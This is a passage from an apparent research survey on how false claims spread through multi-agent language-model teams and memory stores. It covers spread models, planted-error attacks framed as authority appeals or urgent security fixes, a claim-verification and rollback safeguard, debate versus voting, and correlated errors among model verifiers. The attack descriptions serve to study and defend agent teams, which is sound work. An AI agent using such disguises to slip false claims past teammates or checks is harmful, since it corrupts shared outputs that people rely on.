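| All read one another | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | yes (1.48 > 0.025) | 4 points | 98.2% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | no (0 < 0.005) | 3 points | 92.0% |
| Chain with random backward links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0 to 1.73 | yes, if there is any backward link | 7 points | 82.3% |

The close fits are weaker evidence than they look, since each uses two adjustable rates to match four averages. The codeword also had no meaning, so β measures how readily agents copied a string rather than how readily they believed a false statement. When the researchers fitted the model to logs from their own attack experiments, in which the false claim was part of a task, the mean squared error rose to 0.029, a typical error of about 17 percentage points.

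Those logs also show that the shape of the network alone does not determine how errors spread. CrewAI and LangGraph, two frameworks for building agent teams, both connected their agents in a star. CrewAI had a fitted β of 0.22, and the attacks succeeded in 42% of its runs. For LangGraph, the figures were 0.47 and 99.7%.

### Why the condition fails for one-way chains

In the one-way chain, βρ(A) is zero, so the condition implies that a rare claim will die out, but in the experiment the codeword reached 92% of the agents. Each multiplication of s by the chain's matrix moves an error one agent further along, and after five multiplications the result is zero. The error never returns to an agent it has passed, so it cannot grow through a loop, but it can still reach everyone downstream. The same is true of any team whose work flows in one direction, including the team in the running example,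 where the writer adopts the error 98.8% of the time.

The condition describes long-run behavior, but an error in a chain does its damage as it passes from one agent to the next. With a correction rate of 0.005, even the first agent's probability of holding the claim would take about 140 rounds to halve, and the runs lasted five. A better measure for a chain is reach, the probability that the error gets through a given number of links. If each agent runs once, this probability is βᵏ for k links, or 72% for four links with β = 0.92.

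Xie and colleagues fit their equation to the chain and report its high final infection rate, but they don't address the conflict with their condition. They report the margin βρ(A) − δ only for a star and a fully connected network. In their limitations section, they describe the condition as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk. The fitting procedure also obscures what happens along a chain, because it starts every agent at the average infection rate after the first round. The first agent reads no other agent's messages, so its fitted probability can never rise above that level, and the last agent starts with some probability of infection before any message could have reached it. The model can therefore match the average infection rate while assigning the error to the wrong agents.

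Checking each link lowers β, but the benefit depends on whether the checkers miss the same errors. Suppose each link has a checker that catches 80% of errors. If the checks are independent, β falls from 0.92 to 0.184, and the chance that an error crosses four links falls from 72% to 0.1%. If every checker misses the same errors, one in five errors passes all the checks, and the chance of crossing four links falls only to about 14%.

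In the fully connected network, the same independent checks would reduce β from 0.37 to 0.074 and βρ(A) to 0.30, still well above the correction rate of 0.025. The checks would need a catch rate of more than 98% to bring βρ(A) below the correction rate. A lower β still slows the spread, which may be enough in a short run. With Xie and colleagues' own safeguard in place, the margin stayed between 0.07 and 0.15, yet only 4% to 18% of agents held the claim at the end.

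### A memory that only grows

An agent that saves its answers and later retrieves them can repeat its own mistakes, even with no other agents involved. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* models this with a single agent and a store from which nothing is deleted. At each step, the agent retrieves k records, uses them to answer a question and adds its answer to the store. The model would also apply to a shared memory if all the agents using it read and copied in the same way.

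The model describes the agent's behaviour with a copy function γ(φ), which is the probability that the agent's answer gives a false value when a fraction φ of the retrieved records give one. The researchers measured this function directly from logged retrievals and answers.

Let f be the share of false records in a store of n. Random retrieval will sometimes return more false records than f would suggest and sometimes fewer. Averaging γ over these possible draws gives g(f), the probability that the next record is false. The store then holds nf + g(f) false records on average, out of n + 1, so the expected change in the false share is

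(nf + g(f)) / (n + 1) − f = (g(f) − f) / (n + 1)

The false share tends to rise if the agent writes false records more often than they already occur in the store, and to fall if it writes them less often. An agent that repeats one retrieved record at random has γ(φ) = φ, so the expected share does not change, which is the same martingale as in the debate model. An agent that follows the majority of eight retrieved records amplifies whichever type of record is more common. In a large store where 90% of the records are false, it writes a false record 99.5% of the time.

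The equation gives only the average direction, so it produces one path from a given starting point. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, however, runs with the same starting mix could end up mostly true or almost entirely false. For four of the five models tested, the equation pointed towards the truth at the start, yet some of their runs ended almost entirely false. The paper attributes the split to the measured copy function combined with chance, and reports that it has no mechanism for how the chance effects build up.

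The limit on how bad the store can get follows from counting. In the main setup, the store began with ten records, nine of them false, and the agent added 150 more. The one true record could never leave, so at most 159 of the final 160 records could be false, or 99.4%. In general, if the store starts with n₀ records, F of them false, and then receives W unverified records and R verified true ones, the false share cannot exceed

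(F + W) / (n₀ + W + R)

If 15 of the 150 additions are verified true, for example, the ceiling falls to 144 of 160, or 90%.

The ceiling guarantees that a true record stays in the store, but not that the agent will see it. If retrieval picks 8 of the 160 records at random, it includes the single true one 5% of the time. Retrieval by similarity of meaning would change these odds and could return the same records at every step.

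### Early and late corrections

Adding a true record to a store of n leaves the number of false records unchanged and increases the total by one, so the false share changes from f to

f × n / (n + 1)

Adding one true record to a store of ten records, nine of them false, lowers the false share from 90% to 81.8%. In a store of 159 records with the same false share, adding one true record lowers the share only to 89.4%.

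When several true records are added, their factors multiply. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* takes the logarithm of the product and calls the total reduction "log-dilution". Each true record contributes about 1/n, where n is the size of the store when the record arrives. For 15 true records among 150 additions to a store of ten, the paper's sums of these contributions are 0.947 if the true records all come first, 0.332 if they are evenly spaced and 0.099 if they all come last.

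This does not mean that order matters for its own sake. If every other addition were fixed in advance, the store would end up with the same contents in any order. Timing matters because the agent reads the store before it writes, so an early true record can change many later answers. An agent that repeats a random retrieved record makes the difference easy to calculate, because its own additions leave the expected false share where it was:

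| When the 15 true records arrive | Combined factor | Expected false share after 150 additions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 36% |
| Evenly spaced | 0.72 | 65% |
| Last | 0.91 | 82% |
| No true records | 1 | 90% |

If instead the agent ignored the store and wrote a false record 90% of the time, all three schedules would end at 82%. Real agents fall between these cases or amplify the majority, so the exact percentages will differ, but the paper's experiments found the same order.

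As the store grows, a team must add more true records to correct it. At the start, when nine of the ten records are false, the team would need to add eight true records to reduce the false share to one half. After 150 steps, when 159 of 160 are false, it would need to add 158. Rollback avoids the need for these additions by removing false records. However, once records can be deleted, the ceiling is no longer guaranteed, because a faulty rollback could delete the last true record.

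## Experiments on claims passed from agent to agent

In the network model of error spread, an agent either adopts a false claim or avoids it. In experiments, agents also reword claims, add details to them, and delete true statements along with false ones. Whether a chain of agents seems to reduce or multiply errors depends partly on which of these changes the researchers count as errors.

### Answers revised along a chain

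*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains of GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Half the chains had two agents and half had three. Each agent read the original prompt and all earlier answers, then wrote its own. In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

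To compute the score, a language model and some fixed rules split each answer into single claims. Each claim gets a rule score and a judge score. The rule score compares the claim's vector with the vectors of reference facts and of typical hallucinations:

rule score = ((1 − s) + λψ) / (1 + λ)

Here s is the similarity to the closest reference fact, ψ measures the resemblance to the closest hallucination pattern, and λ sets how much the patterns count. For the judge score, a language model divides its probability among five verdicts: correct, unsupported inference, fabrication, contradiction, and inconsistency with the context. The software turns these probabilities into one number. The score for the whole answer is

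H = w × (average rule score) + (1 − w) × (average judge score)

The weight w grows when the claims match the reference facts closely and evenly.

H does not measure the share of claims that are false. If λ is 1 and the vectors have unit length, even a claim identical to a reference fact has a rule score of at least 0.13, because ψ cannot fall below 0.27. Changing a digit barely affects vector similarity, so "revenue grew 14%" in the running example would also get a low rule score. The judge would have to catch the mistake, but its prompt contains the claim and its context without any reference facts.

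### How the score and accuracy can fall together

The paper describes factual accuracy as agreement between an answer's claims and the reference facts, without giving a formula. Suppose it is the share of claims that are true, and an answer makes ten claims:

- Four are true and match the reference facts, with scores of 0.2 each.
- Four are true details that the reference facts do not cover, with scores of 0.5 each.
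- Two are false, with scores of 0.8 each.

The average hallucination score is 0.44 and accuracy is 80%. If the next agent deletes the four true details, accuracy falls to 67% and the average hallucination score falls to 0.40, which counts as an improvement even though both false claims remain.

The claim-by-claim results suggest that some of this happened. From one agent to the next, 35.2% of the claims in the paper's table became correct, 19.4% became less wrong, 21.3% stayed false and 7.3% became worse. The agents deleted 11.4%, changed the meaning of 1.6%, and distorted or needlessly removed another 3.8% that had been true. These categories add up to 100% but include no true claims that stayed true, so the table doesn't show what share of all true claims the agents lost, which would be the false-alarm rate of this kind of revision.

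The order of the models explains part of the fall in the score. GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for first agents to six decimal places, and LLaMA's equals the score for third agents. The main runs therefore seem to have always started with GPT-5.3, followed by DeepSeek-V3, with LLaMA in third place in the three-agent chains. Jamshidi and colleagues also tried all six orders, two for each final model:

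| Last model in the chain | Final hallucination scores | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.263 and 0.271 | 0.772 and 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 and 0.304 | 0.776 and 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 and 0.338 | 0.789 and 0.791 |

Chains that end with LLaMA have both the lowest scores and the lowest accuracy, so it is fairer to compare GPT-5.3 with itself. It scored 0.417 when it answered first and at most 0.338 when it answered last, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.79. Reading earlier answers seems to have helped it, but by little more than half the improvement in the headline figures.

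New evidence helped accuracy more than revision did. A single model given retrieved documents reached an accuracy of 0.815 in one table and 0.798 in another, both higher than any chain's accuracy. The paper also announces tests with planted errors and with chains of five and seven agents but reports no results for them.

### Six agents under attack

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) examines planted errors. Six agents, two each of GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, answered 1,317 questions over five rounds. Most questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and the rest were trivia. In each round, each agent read the previous answers of the agents it was connected to. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that are unsupported and incorrect, and the "amplification factor" is the rate in the last round divided by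 the rate in the first.

The paper reports this factor for runs without an attack and for three attacks. It also gives the rates round by round, from which the same factor can be calculated:

| Condition | Rate in round 1 | Rate in round 5 | Factor from these rates | Factor the paper reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Two agents make matching false claims | 7.1% | 11.2% | 1.58 | 1.12 |
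| One agent plants false claims in round 1 | 8.2% | 14.6% | 1.78 | 1.28 |
| The verifier leans towards accepting false claims | 8.9% | 16.4% | 1.84 | 1.45 |

By either calculation, errors grew only under attack. More centralized networks also had higher hallucination rates under attack: 9.1% when the agents formed a ring, 12.6% when they all read one another, and 13.9% when a few hubs had most of the links.

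Jamshidi then added a three-part defence. It checks each claim with an external verifier, gives less weight to agents whose claims often fail verification, and disconnects any agent whose hallucination rate exceeds a threshold. The full defence reduced the overall hallucination rate under attack from 11.8% to 7.2% and raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.7%. Verification alone reduced the rate to 8.9%, reweighting alone to 9.7% and disconnection alone to 10.4%. A stricter disconnection threshold lowered the rate to 6.1%, but it disconnected almost two of the six agents on average and reduced accuracy to 84.1%.

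The defence depends on an accurate verifier. When Jamshidi corrupted 30% of the verifier's decisions at random, the hallucination rate rose to 11.9%, about the same as with no defence. Compared with human judgements on 1,000 claims, the verifier had a recall of 91.4% and a false-positive rate of 4.1%. If a "positive" is a claim judged false, these are the shares of false claims it caught and of true claims it wrongly flagged. However, the same table gives a false-negative rate of 5.7%, which would mean it caught 94.3% of false claims.

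Other figures in the paper also conflict. The rate without an attack is 1.8% in one table and 0.6% in another. The paper counts 31,608 agent outputs, or 24 per question, but six agents produce 30 outputs in a single five-round run, and the paper reports 100 repetitions of every configuration. The contrast between attacked and unattacked runs is more credible than the exact sizes of the effects.

### Unsupported claims with and without records

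Neither study gave the agents a record of where a claim came from. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) tested whether such a record helps. They took their starting claims from those labelled "not enough info" in FEVER, a dataset of 185,445 statements that people checked against Wikipedia. Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts these claims, so some of them may be true.

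Each claim passed through five agents in a row. Every agent started with an empty context and was told to write "a concise verified summary" for the next agent, but none received new evidence or could verify anything. The models were small and open: Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Granite 3.3 8B. Each model ran in a chain of five copies of itself, and a mixed chain used all five models in the order listed. Cao and Dou ran each claim three times in every chain. They do not state the number of claims, but the percentages are consistent with 500.

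In the text-only condition, an agent saw only the previous agent's summary and replied in plain text. In the other condition, it received a structured record of the claim, its support status, source, evidence and transmission history, and had to return all of these in the same format.

To classify the changes, Cao and Dou first ran a separate test for contradiction, then ran an entailment model in both directions. An output is equivalent if it and the original claim imply each other, expanded if only the output implies the original, contracted if only the original implies the output, and lost if neither implies the other. The researchers chose the cut-offs that best matched 145 labels proposed by a language model and corrected by a person, but they do not report the classifier's accuracy.

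The table gives the results after five agents, with examples of what each category would mean for the claim "revenue grew 14%".

| Result | Example | Same model, text | Same model, records | Mixed chain, text | Mixed chain, records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | "Revenue rose by 14%" | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Expanded | "Revenue grew 14% on strong exports" | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
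| Contracted | "Revenue grew" | 3.87% | 0.04% | 6.73% | 0.13% |
| Contradicted | "Revenue did not grow" | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Lost | "The company had a good year" | 7.43% | 0.95% | 12.33% | 1.40% |

Cao and Dou also split each output into small factual units and calculated the share that neither the original claim nor the available evidence supported. With text only, this share reached 31% in the same-model chains and 59% in the mixed chain. With records, it was 2% and 3%.

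Without records, much of the damage happened early or at one model. In the same-model chains, a quarter of the claims had changed after the first agent, and the next four agents changed only another 12%. In the mixed chain, the share of equivalent claims fell from 79.27% to 41.60% at Mistral, the fourth agent. This chain always had the same order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using Mistral from the effect of being fourth.

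An agent passed the test for preserving a record if it returned every field as it had received it. Mistral passed for only 64.60% of claims, and Granite, the next agent in the chain, passed for 99.93%. Granite did not repair damaged records, but it could pass by copying them accurately. Between 64.2% and 64.6% of runs in the mixed chain passed at all five stages.

### Preserving a claim without checking it

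In this experiment, an agent that copied a false claim word for word got the best possible result, while an agent that corrected the claim would have counted as contradicting it. The fall in contradictions from 20.67% to 2.07% therefore shows that the agents preserved claims more faithfully, but some of the contradictions that disappeared may have been corrections.

The records could still help a reader at the end of the chain. An intact record preserves an unsupported claim in its original form with the label "not enough info", so a later agent or a person knows to check it. When agents pass on only text, the claim ends up looking like any other, often with invented details. The experiment measured whether the label survived but not whether anyone acted on it.

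The label also has to be right from the start. Here, FEVER's human annotators supplied it. In the running example, the search agent would have filled in the record itself, and since it had misread the filing, it would probably have marked "revenue grew 14%" as supported. The record would then have passed the wrong figure and status to the writer unchanged.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from provenance. The record put the claim in a separate field and required the agent to return that field, which makes copying the easiest response. In the first three stages of the mixed chain, all outputs with records were equivalent to the original, and their average vector distance from it rounded to zero, which suggests near-verbatim copying. By contrast, an agent asked to summarise a single sentence has little to condense and may elaborate instead. A control that kept the structured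 format but removed the source and status would show what the provenance fields add. Cao and Dou did not test this and list the contribution of individual components as future work.

### Why the two chains point in opposite directions

In *Hallucination Cascade*, answers improved along the chain by the paper's own score. In the text-only chains of Cao and Dou, unsupported details accumulated. The results are compatible, because one score compares claims with reference facts and the other measures compare them with the original claim. The same action can therefore count as progress in one study and damage in the other:

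| What an agent does | Cascade score | Comparison with the original claim |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a false claim | improves | contradicted or lost |
| Copies a false claim | stays the same | equivalent, the best result |
| Adds a true detail from memory | improves if a reference fact is close to it | expanded, with an unsupported detail |
| Deletes a doubtful claim from a longer answer | improves | contracted |

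The tasks also differed. The agents in the cascade study saw the original prompt and answered questions on well-known topics, so they could use what they had learned in training to correct earlier answers. The agents in the other study received one isolated claim, chosen because it could not be confirmed or refuted from Wikipedia. They were also much smaller models. The order of the models reinforced both trends. The three-agent cascades ended with the model that had the lowest hallucination scores, and the mixed chain had the model with the largest drop in fourth place.

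A chain of agents without outside evidence can thus improve answers to questions its models know something about. But when a claim concerns something they don't know, such as a figure in a company filing, adding agents mainly increases the chance that one of them will alter it.

### Blocking false claims between agents

Xie and colleagues built a safeguard that verifies claims and can stop them. To show why a team might need one, they first planted an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks they tested, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and in the sixth, 89% did. Some of these teams had reviewers. When they planted an error with the coordinator of a star-shaped team, it infected all the agents, but when they planted it with a helper, the infection rate was only 10% in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI.

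The safeguard is a layer of software between the agents. It reads each message before delivery and leaves the links between agents as they are. It works in five steps:

1. **Splitting.** GPT-4o-mini, a small model, breaks the message into single claims.
2. **Recording ancestry.** The software adds each claim to a "lineage graph" with its source and time, and links it to claims that support or contradict it. The graph keeps confirmed claims separate from unverified ones.
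3. **Screening.** An entailment model compares the claim with the confirmed claims. It marks the claim green if they imply it, red if they contradict it, and yellow if they do neither.
4. **Targeted verification.** In "strict" mode, GPT-4o-mini checks every yellow claim against a knowledge base. In "balanced" mode, it checks only those from influential agents, such as coordinators and summarisers. In "speed" mode, it checks none. Unresolved yellow claims go out with a warning tag and stay unconfirmed.
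5. **Rollback.** If any claim is red, the software holds the message and returns it to its author with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. After a fixed number of attempts, it removes the claims that are still red.

Rollback here means stopping a message before delivery, a narrower sense than elsewhere in this field. The published procedure has no step for withdrawing a claim that other agents have already used.

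In the running example, the search agent's "revenue grew 14%" would start as yellow, because no confirmed claim mentions growth. In speed mode, the claim would reach the analyst with a warning tag. In strict mode, the verifier would catch it if the knowledge base contained the filing, and would otherwise pass it on with the same tag. The worst outcome would occur if the verifier misread the filing and confirmed the 14%. The software would then mark the figure green wherever an agent repeated it, and would block an agent that reported the correct 4%.

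### Protection and cost

Xie and colleagues tested the safeguard on data analysis, mathematics and general-knowledge tasks in three frameworks (MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph). They planted a false claim as a plain statement, as an appeal to authority with phrases such as "per company policy", or as an urgent security fix. Without a defence, the plain version rarely succeeded, while the disguised versions corrupted the final output in 77% to 100% of runs.

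The comparison included three other defences. In self-reflection, each agent reviews its own output before sending it. AGrail, an existing guardrail, checks whole messages. The control-flow guard checks whether each transfer of work between agents follows permitted routes. The table gives averages over frameworks and attacks, with tokens and time averaged only over runs that ended with a usable, uninfected output.

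| Defence | Final output not infected | Usable and not infected | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Safeguard, speed mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Safeguard, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Safeguard, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

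The second column of results is more informative, because a defence can prevent infection by stopping the work altogether. For instance, against the appeal to authority in LangGraph, AGrail kept 90% of the final outputs free of infection, but none of them was usable. Self-reflection let the work continue but stopped few disguised claims, fewer than 1% of them in LangGraph. An agent that reviews its own message without new evidence has little reason to doubt a claim it has just accepted.

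According to the paper's summary, the safeguard prevents final infection in at least 89% of runs across its modes. That figure is the average for speed mode, which prevented infection in only 58.3% of runs against the appeal to authority in LangGraph. Against the fake security fix in the same framework, all three modes reached 76.7%, so the extra verification in strict mode made no difference there. The 89% average includes the plain attack, which mostly fails anyway. For the disguised attacks alone, speed mode averages 86% and strict mode 93%.

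Strict mode uses 2.7 times as many tokens as speed mode and prevents infection in another 5% of runs. Unprotected runs in a separate test used 7,365 tokens and took 41 seconds. All these results depend on a knowledge base the researchers built. A team whose knowledge base covered less of its work would have more unresolved claims. The attackers did not adapt to the safeguard, and Xie and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to later work.

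### Why detection needs rollback

To find out which parts matter, Xie and colleagues removed them one at a time from strict mode:

| Version | Final output not infected | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Without splitting into claims | 40.0% | 11,663 |
| Without screening and verification | 14.4% | 14,708 |
| Without blocking and rollback | 3.1% | 34,991 |
| No safeguard | 2.2% | 7,365 |

The version without blocking and rollback still screened and verified claims, using nearly five times as many tokens as an unprotected team, but it gave almost no protection because the false claims still reached the other agents. An agent can build on a claim in its prompt even if the software has recorded elsewhere that the claim is false, and every later message that relies on it then needs correcting too. In a related test, an average of one round was contaminated before a correction at the second step, compared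 with 3.9 rounds before a correction at the sixth.

Splitting messages makes blocking more precise. If the software can only judge a whole message, it may not reject one that contains one false sentence among ten true ones. The result without splitting has a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, which the paper treats as a sign of instability. However, any yes-or-no outcome that occurs in 40% of runs has this standard deviation, so it is not a sign of instability.

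Warnings may still be useful despite this test's result. In speed mode, uncertain claims reach the next agent with only a tag, and 89% of final outputs still remained uninfected. But speed mode also blocks claims that contradict confirmed ones, and the experiments do not separate the effect of the tags from that of the blocking.

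## Experiments on agents checking one another

Xie and colleagues' safeguard compared claims with a knowledge base that the researchers had built in advance. Without one, an agent has to judge another agent's claim from what it already knows or can find out. Besides the votes and debates described earlier, researchers have tested three main procedures:

- A separate verifier reads a finished answer and accepts or rejects it.
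- In independent re-derivation, a checker works out its own answer without seeing the first one, and the software compares the two.
- In checking by execution or fresh retrieval, the checker runs a program or opens a source and compares the result with the claim.

These procedures catch different mistakes. In the running example, a program that recalculated the analyst's forecast would catch an arithmetic error but not the misread growth figure.

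### Debate and voting with the same number of answers

In 2023, Du and colleagues introduced debate between agents in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they reported significant gains over a single agent on arithmetic, factual questions and biographies. However, three agents that debate for three rounds write nine answers, while a single agent writes one, so the gains could come from the extra answers rather than the discussion.

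Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, distinguished between these explanations by comparing each debate with a vote over the same number of independent answers. They used 23 open models, most of them small, and 100 questions per task. The table gives average accuracy for one agent, for three agents debating over three rounds, and for a vote over nine independent answers.

| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote |
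|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School maths problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single agent by 3 to 7 points wherever there was room to improve, but the vote did as well or better. The difference between debate and the vote was statistically reliable only on common-sense questions, where the vote did better. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long, because debating agents also have to read one another's answers. With the tokens that debate used, a team could have voted over about 30 answers instead of nine.

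Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. In ten teams of mixed models, accuracy rose from 84.6% after one round to 87.2% after two, then stayed flat through the fifth. Even with three different models per team, debate did worse than voting, scoring 1.04 points lower across 80 teams than a vote over nine answers from the same three models.

Choi and colleagues also compared voting on five agents' first answers with debates that continued for two to five rounds and so produced more answers. Averaged over seven tasks, voting scored 76.9% with Qwen2.5-7B, and the best debate format scored 73.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 72.4% and 69.9%. The Qwen result depends heavily on arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the same debate format scored 76%. On the other six tasks, that format averaged 73.4% and voting averaged 73.2%. With Llama, voting still leads by about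 two points when arithmetic is excluded.

Long debates can look worse than they are because the transcript grows with every round. When it fills the model's context window, the agent returns an empty answer, which the scoring software counts as wrong. In one comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points at first and by 0.06 after they reran the affected debates with a larger window. A developer who uses debate has to allow enough room for every agent's text in every round.

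These experiments mostly use small models. Ferreira and colleagues chose them because the largest models already answer nearly all such questions correctly, leaving little for debate to improve. Larger models might argue better on harder questions, but any gain from debate would still have to exceed the gain from voting with the same budget.

### When correct agents give way

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) reports that agents often abandoned right answers after reading wrong ones. The researchers formed ten teams of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate, which required three times as many answers. Debate reduced the accuracy of all ten teams on common-sense questions, seven teams on academic questions and four on school maths problems. The largest loss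 was in a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents, whose accuracy on academic questions fell from 40.0% to 28.0%.

More agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues then told the agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise the total. This did not significantly reduce the changes from right to wrong, and in many cases increased them.

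Ferreira and colleagues found that helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones. In their debates, agents changed from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of agent-and-question pairs and made harmful changes in 4.0%. The two studies used different models and may also have put different pressure on agents to agree. The prompt in the earlier study asked each agent to use the others' reasoning as advice and give "an updated answer". Neither study isolates the reason their results differ.

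Discussion may not improve a majority vote, even when it corrects more of the agents' answers than it spoils. Suppose three agents each independently answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and the odd one out then always adopts the majority's answer. This changes 12.8% of individual answers from wrong to right and 3.2% from right to wrong, so each agent's accuracy rises from 80% to 89.6%. But a vote on the first answers was already right 89.6% of the time, and the discussion doesn't change its result.

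Debate improves on voting only if it overturns wrong majorities more often than it overturns right ones. Ferreira and colleagues found that mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical agents, but the mixed teams still did slightly worse than voting.

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) studied debate using logic puzzles in which agents had to work out whether each character always lies, always tells the truth, or may do either. The agents discussed one character at a time, so the researchers could see which argument changed which answer. Pressure from the majority made agents less likely to correct mistakes on their own, and answers were most likely to improve when agents responded to valid reasoning. The strength and diversity of the models mattered most, while showing agents one another's confidence or changing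 the order of discussion helped little.

In the martingale model of debate, discussion leaves expected correctness unchanged. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a competing theory, in which debate can provably beat a vote if at least one first answer is strongly consistent with the truth. In practice, an agent with such an answer also has to hold to it under pressure, and the others have to recognise that it is right.

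### How often models make the same mistake

Votes and verifiers are most useful when the agents make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used published answers from two leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
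|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. An error in the answer key would also make models that answered correctly appear to share a mistake. Even so, the overlap weakens independent re-derivation. If a checker is wrong on half the questions that the first model got wrong, and its wrong answers match the first model's 60% of the time, re-derivation confirms 30% of the first model's mistakes. It would confirm about 17% if the checker's wrong answers were instead picked at random from three wrong options.

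On Hugging Face, where the researchers knew how the models were built, sharing a base architecture raised the agreement rate by 7.6 points and coming from the same company raised it by 6.6 points. On Helm, a shared company raised it by only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. The regression predicts that two average models from different companies agree on 60% of their joint errors, and that two models one standard deviation more accurate agree on about 74%. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

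Studies of panels of model judges express the overlap as an effective number of judges, using the earlier formula for checkers that share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026) report similar results for different tasks. The correlation for the ten-judge panel in the table follows from that panel's effective number of judges.

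| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

All nine judges on the panel were right on 290 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item, on average. If the judges chose the same wrong label on each of those 51 items, 15% of the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong.

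Choosing judges from different model families reduces their shared errors but does not eliminate them. *SynthAVE* found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. But at a correlation of 0.34, even an unlimited number of judges would count as fewer than three independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove shared errors.

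Errors can also cluster when a single checker judges several similar answers. Xin (2026) studied this in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, using 24,998 groups of eight answers, each group generated by Qwen2.5-1.5B for one maths problem. The verifiers were programs that compared the model's final answer with the known solution. Such a program may reject a correct fraction because the solution contains a decimal, and it is then likely to reject every answer in the group with the same form. The correlation between verifier errors within groups was 0.53, so eight verdicts carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

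The setting is narrow, with one very small model, maths answers and rule-based programs. The correlation was close to zero for answers that differed only in units or percent signs, but 0.69 for answers with square roots. Xin also warns that some of the clustering may reflect problem difficulty, because harder problems produce more errors across all eight answers. The figure of 1.7 therefore does not apply directly to a team of eight research agents, but it does show that judging more answers to the same question will not average out a checker's systematic weakness.

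### Verifiers and their own mistakes

A model that checks its own answer is likely to repeat the reasoning that led to a mistake. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small models that read both images and text on five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered a question and later judged whether its answer was correct. For the second step, it received the image, the question and its answer, but had no memory of having answered. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

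Part of this could be due to general leniency or to some models' mistakes being more convincing than others'. To separate these effects, Jin and colleagues had every model judge wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. They then fitted a statistical model that accounted for each verifier's leniency and how convincing each model's errors were. All six verifiers were still more likely to accept their own mistakes, with odds ratios between 2.32 and 8.53. At these ratios, a verifier that accepted half of another model's wrong answers would accept between 70% and 90% of comparable wrong answers of its own.

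*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that verifiers were biased towards accepting wrong solutions from themselves and from other models in their family. The more similar a verifier's answers generally were to those of the model it checked, the more wrong solutions it accepted. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from a verifier from another family.

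A verifier from a different model family must also be strong enough to find the errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify errors in the answers of stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at rejecting its own wrong answers, but GPT-5 was also worst at rejecting Gemini's. Gemini's mistakes may therefore have been hard for any verifier to detect. The statistical model in the medical study was meant to remove this kind of effect.

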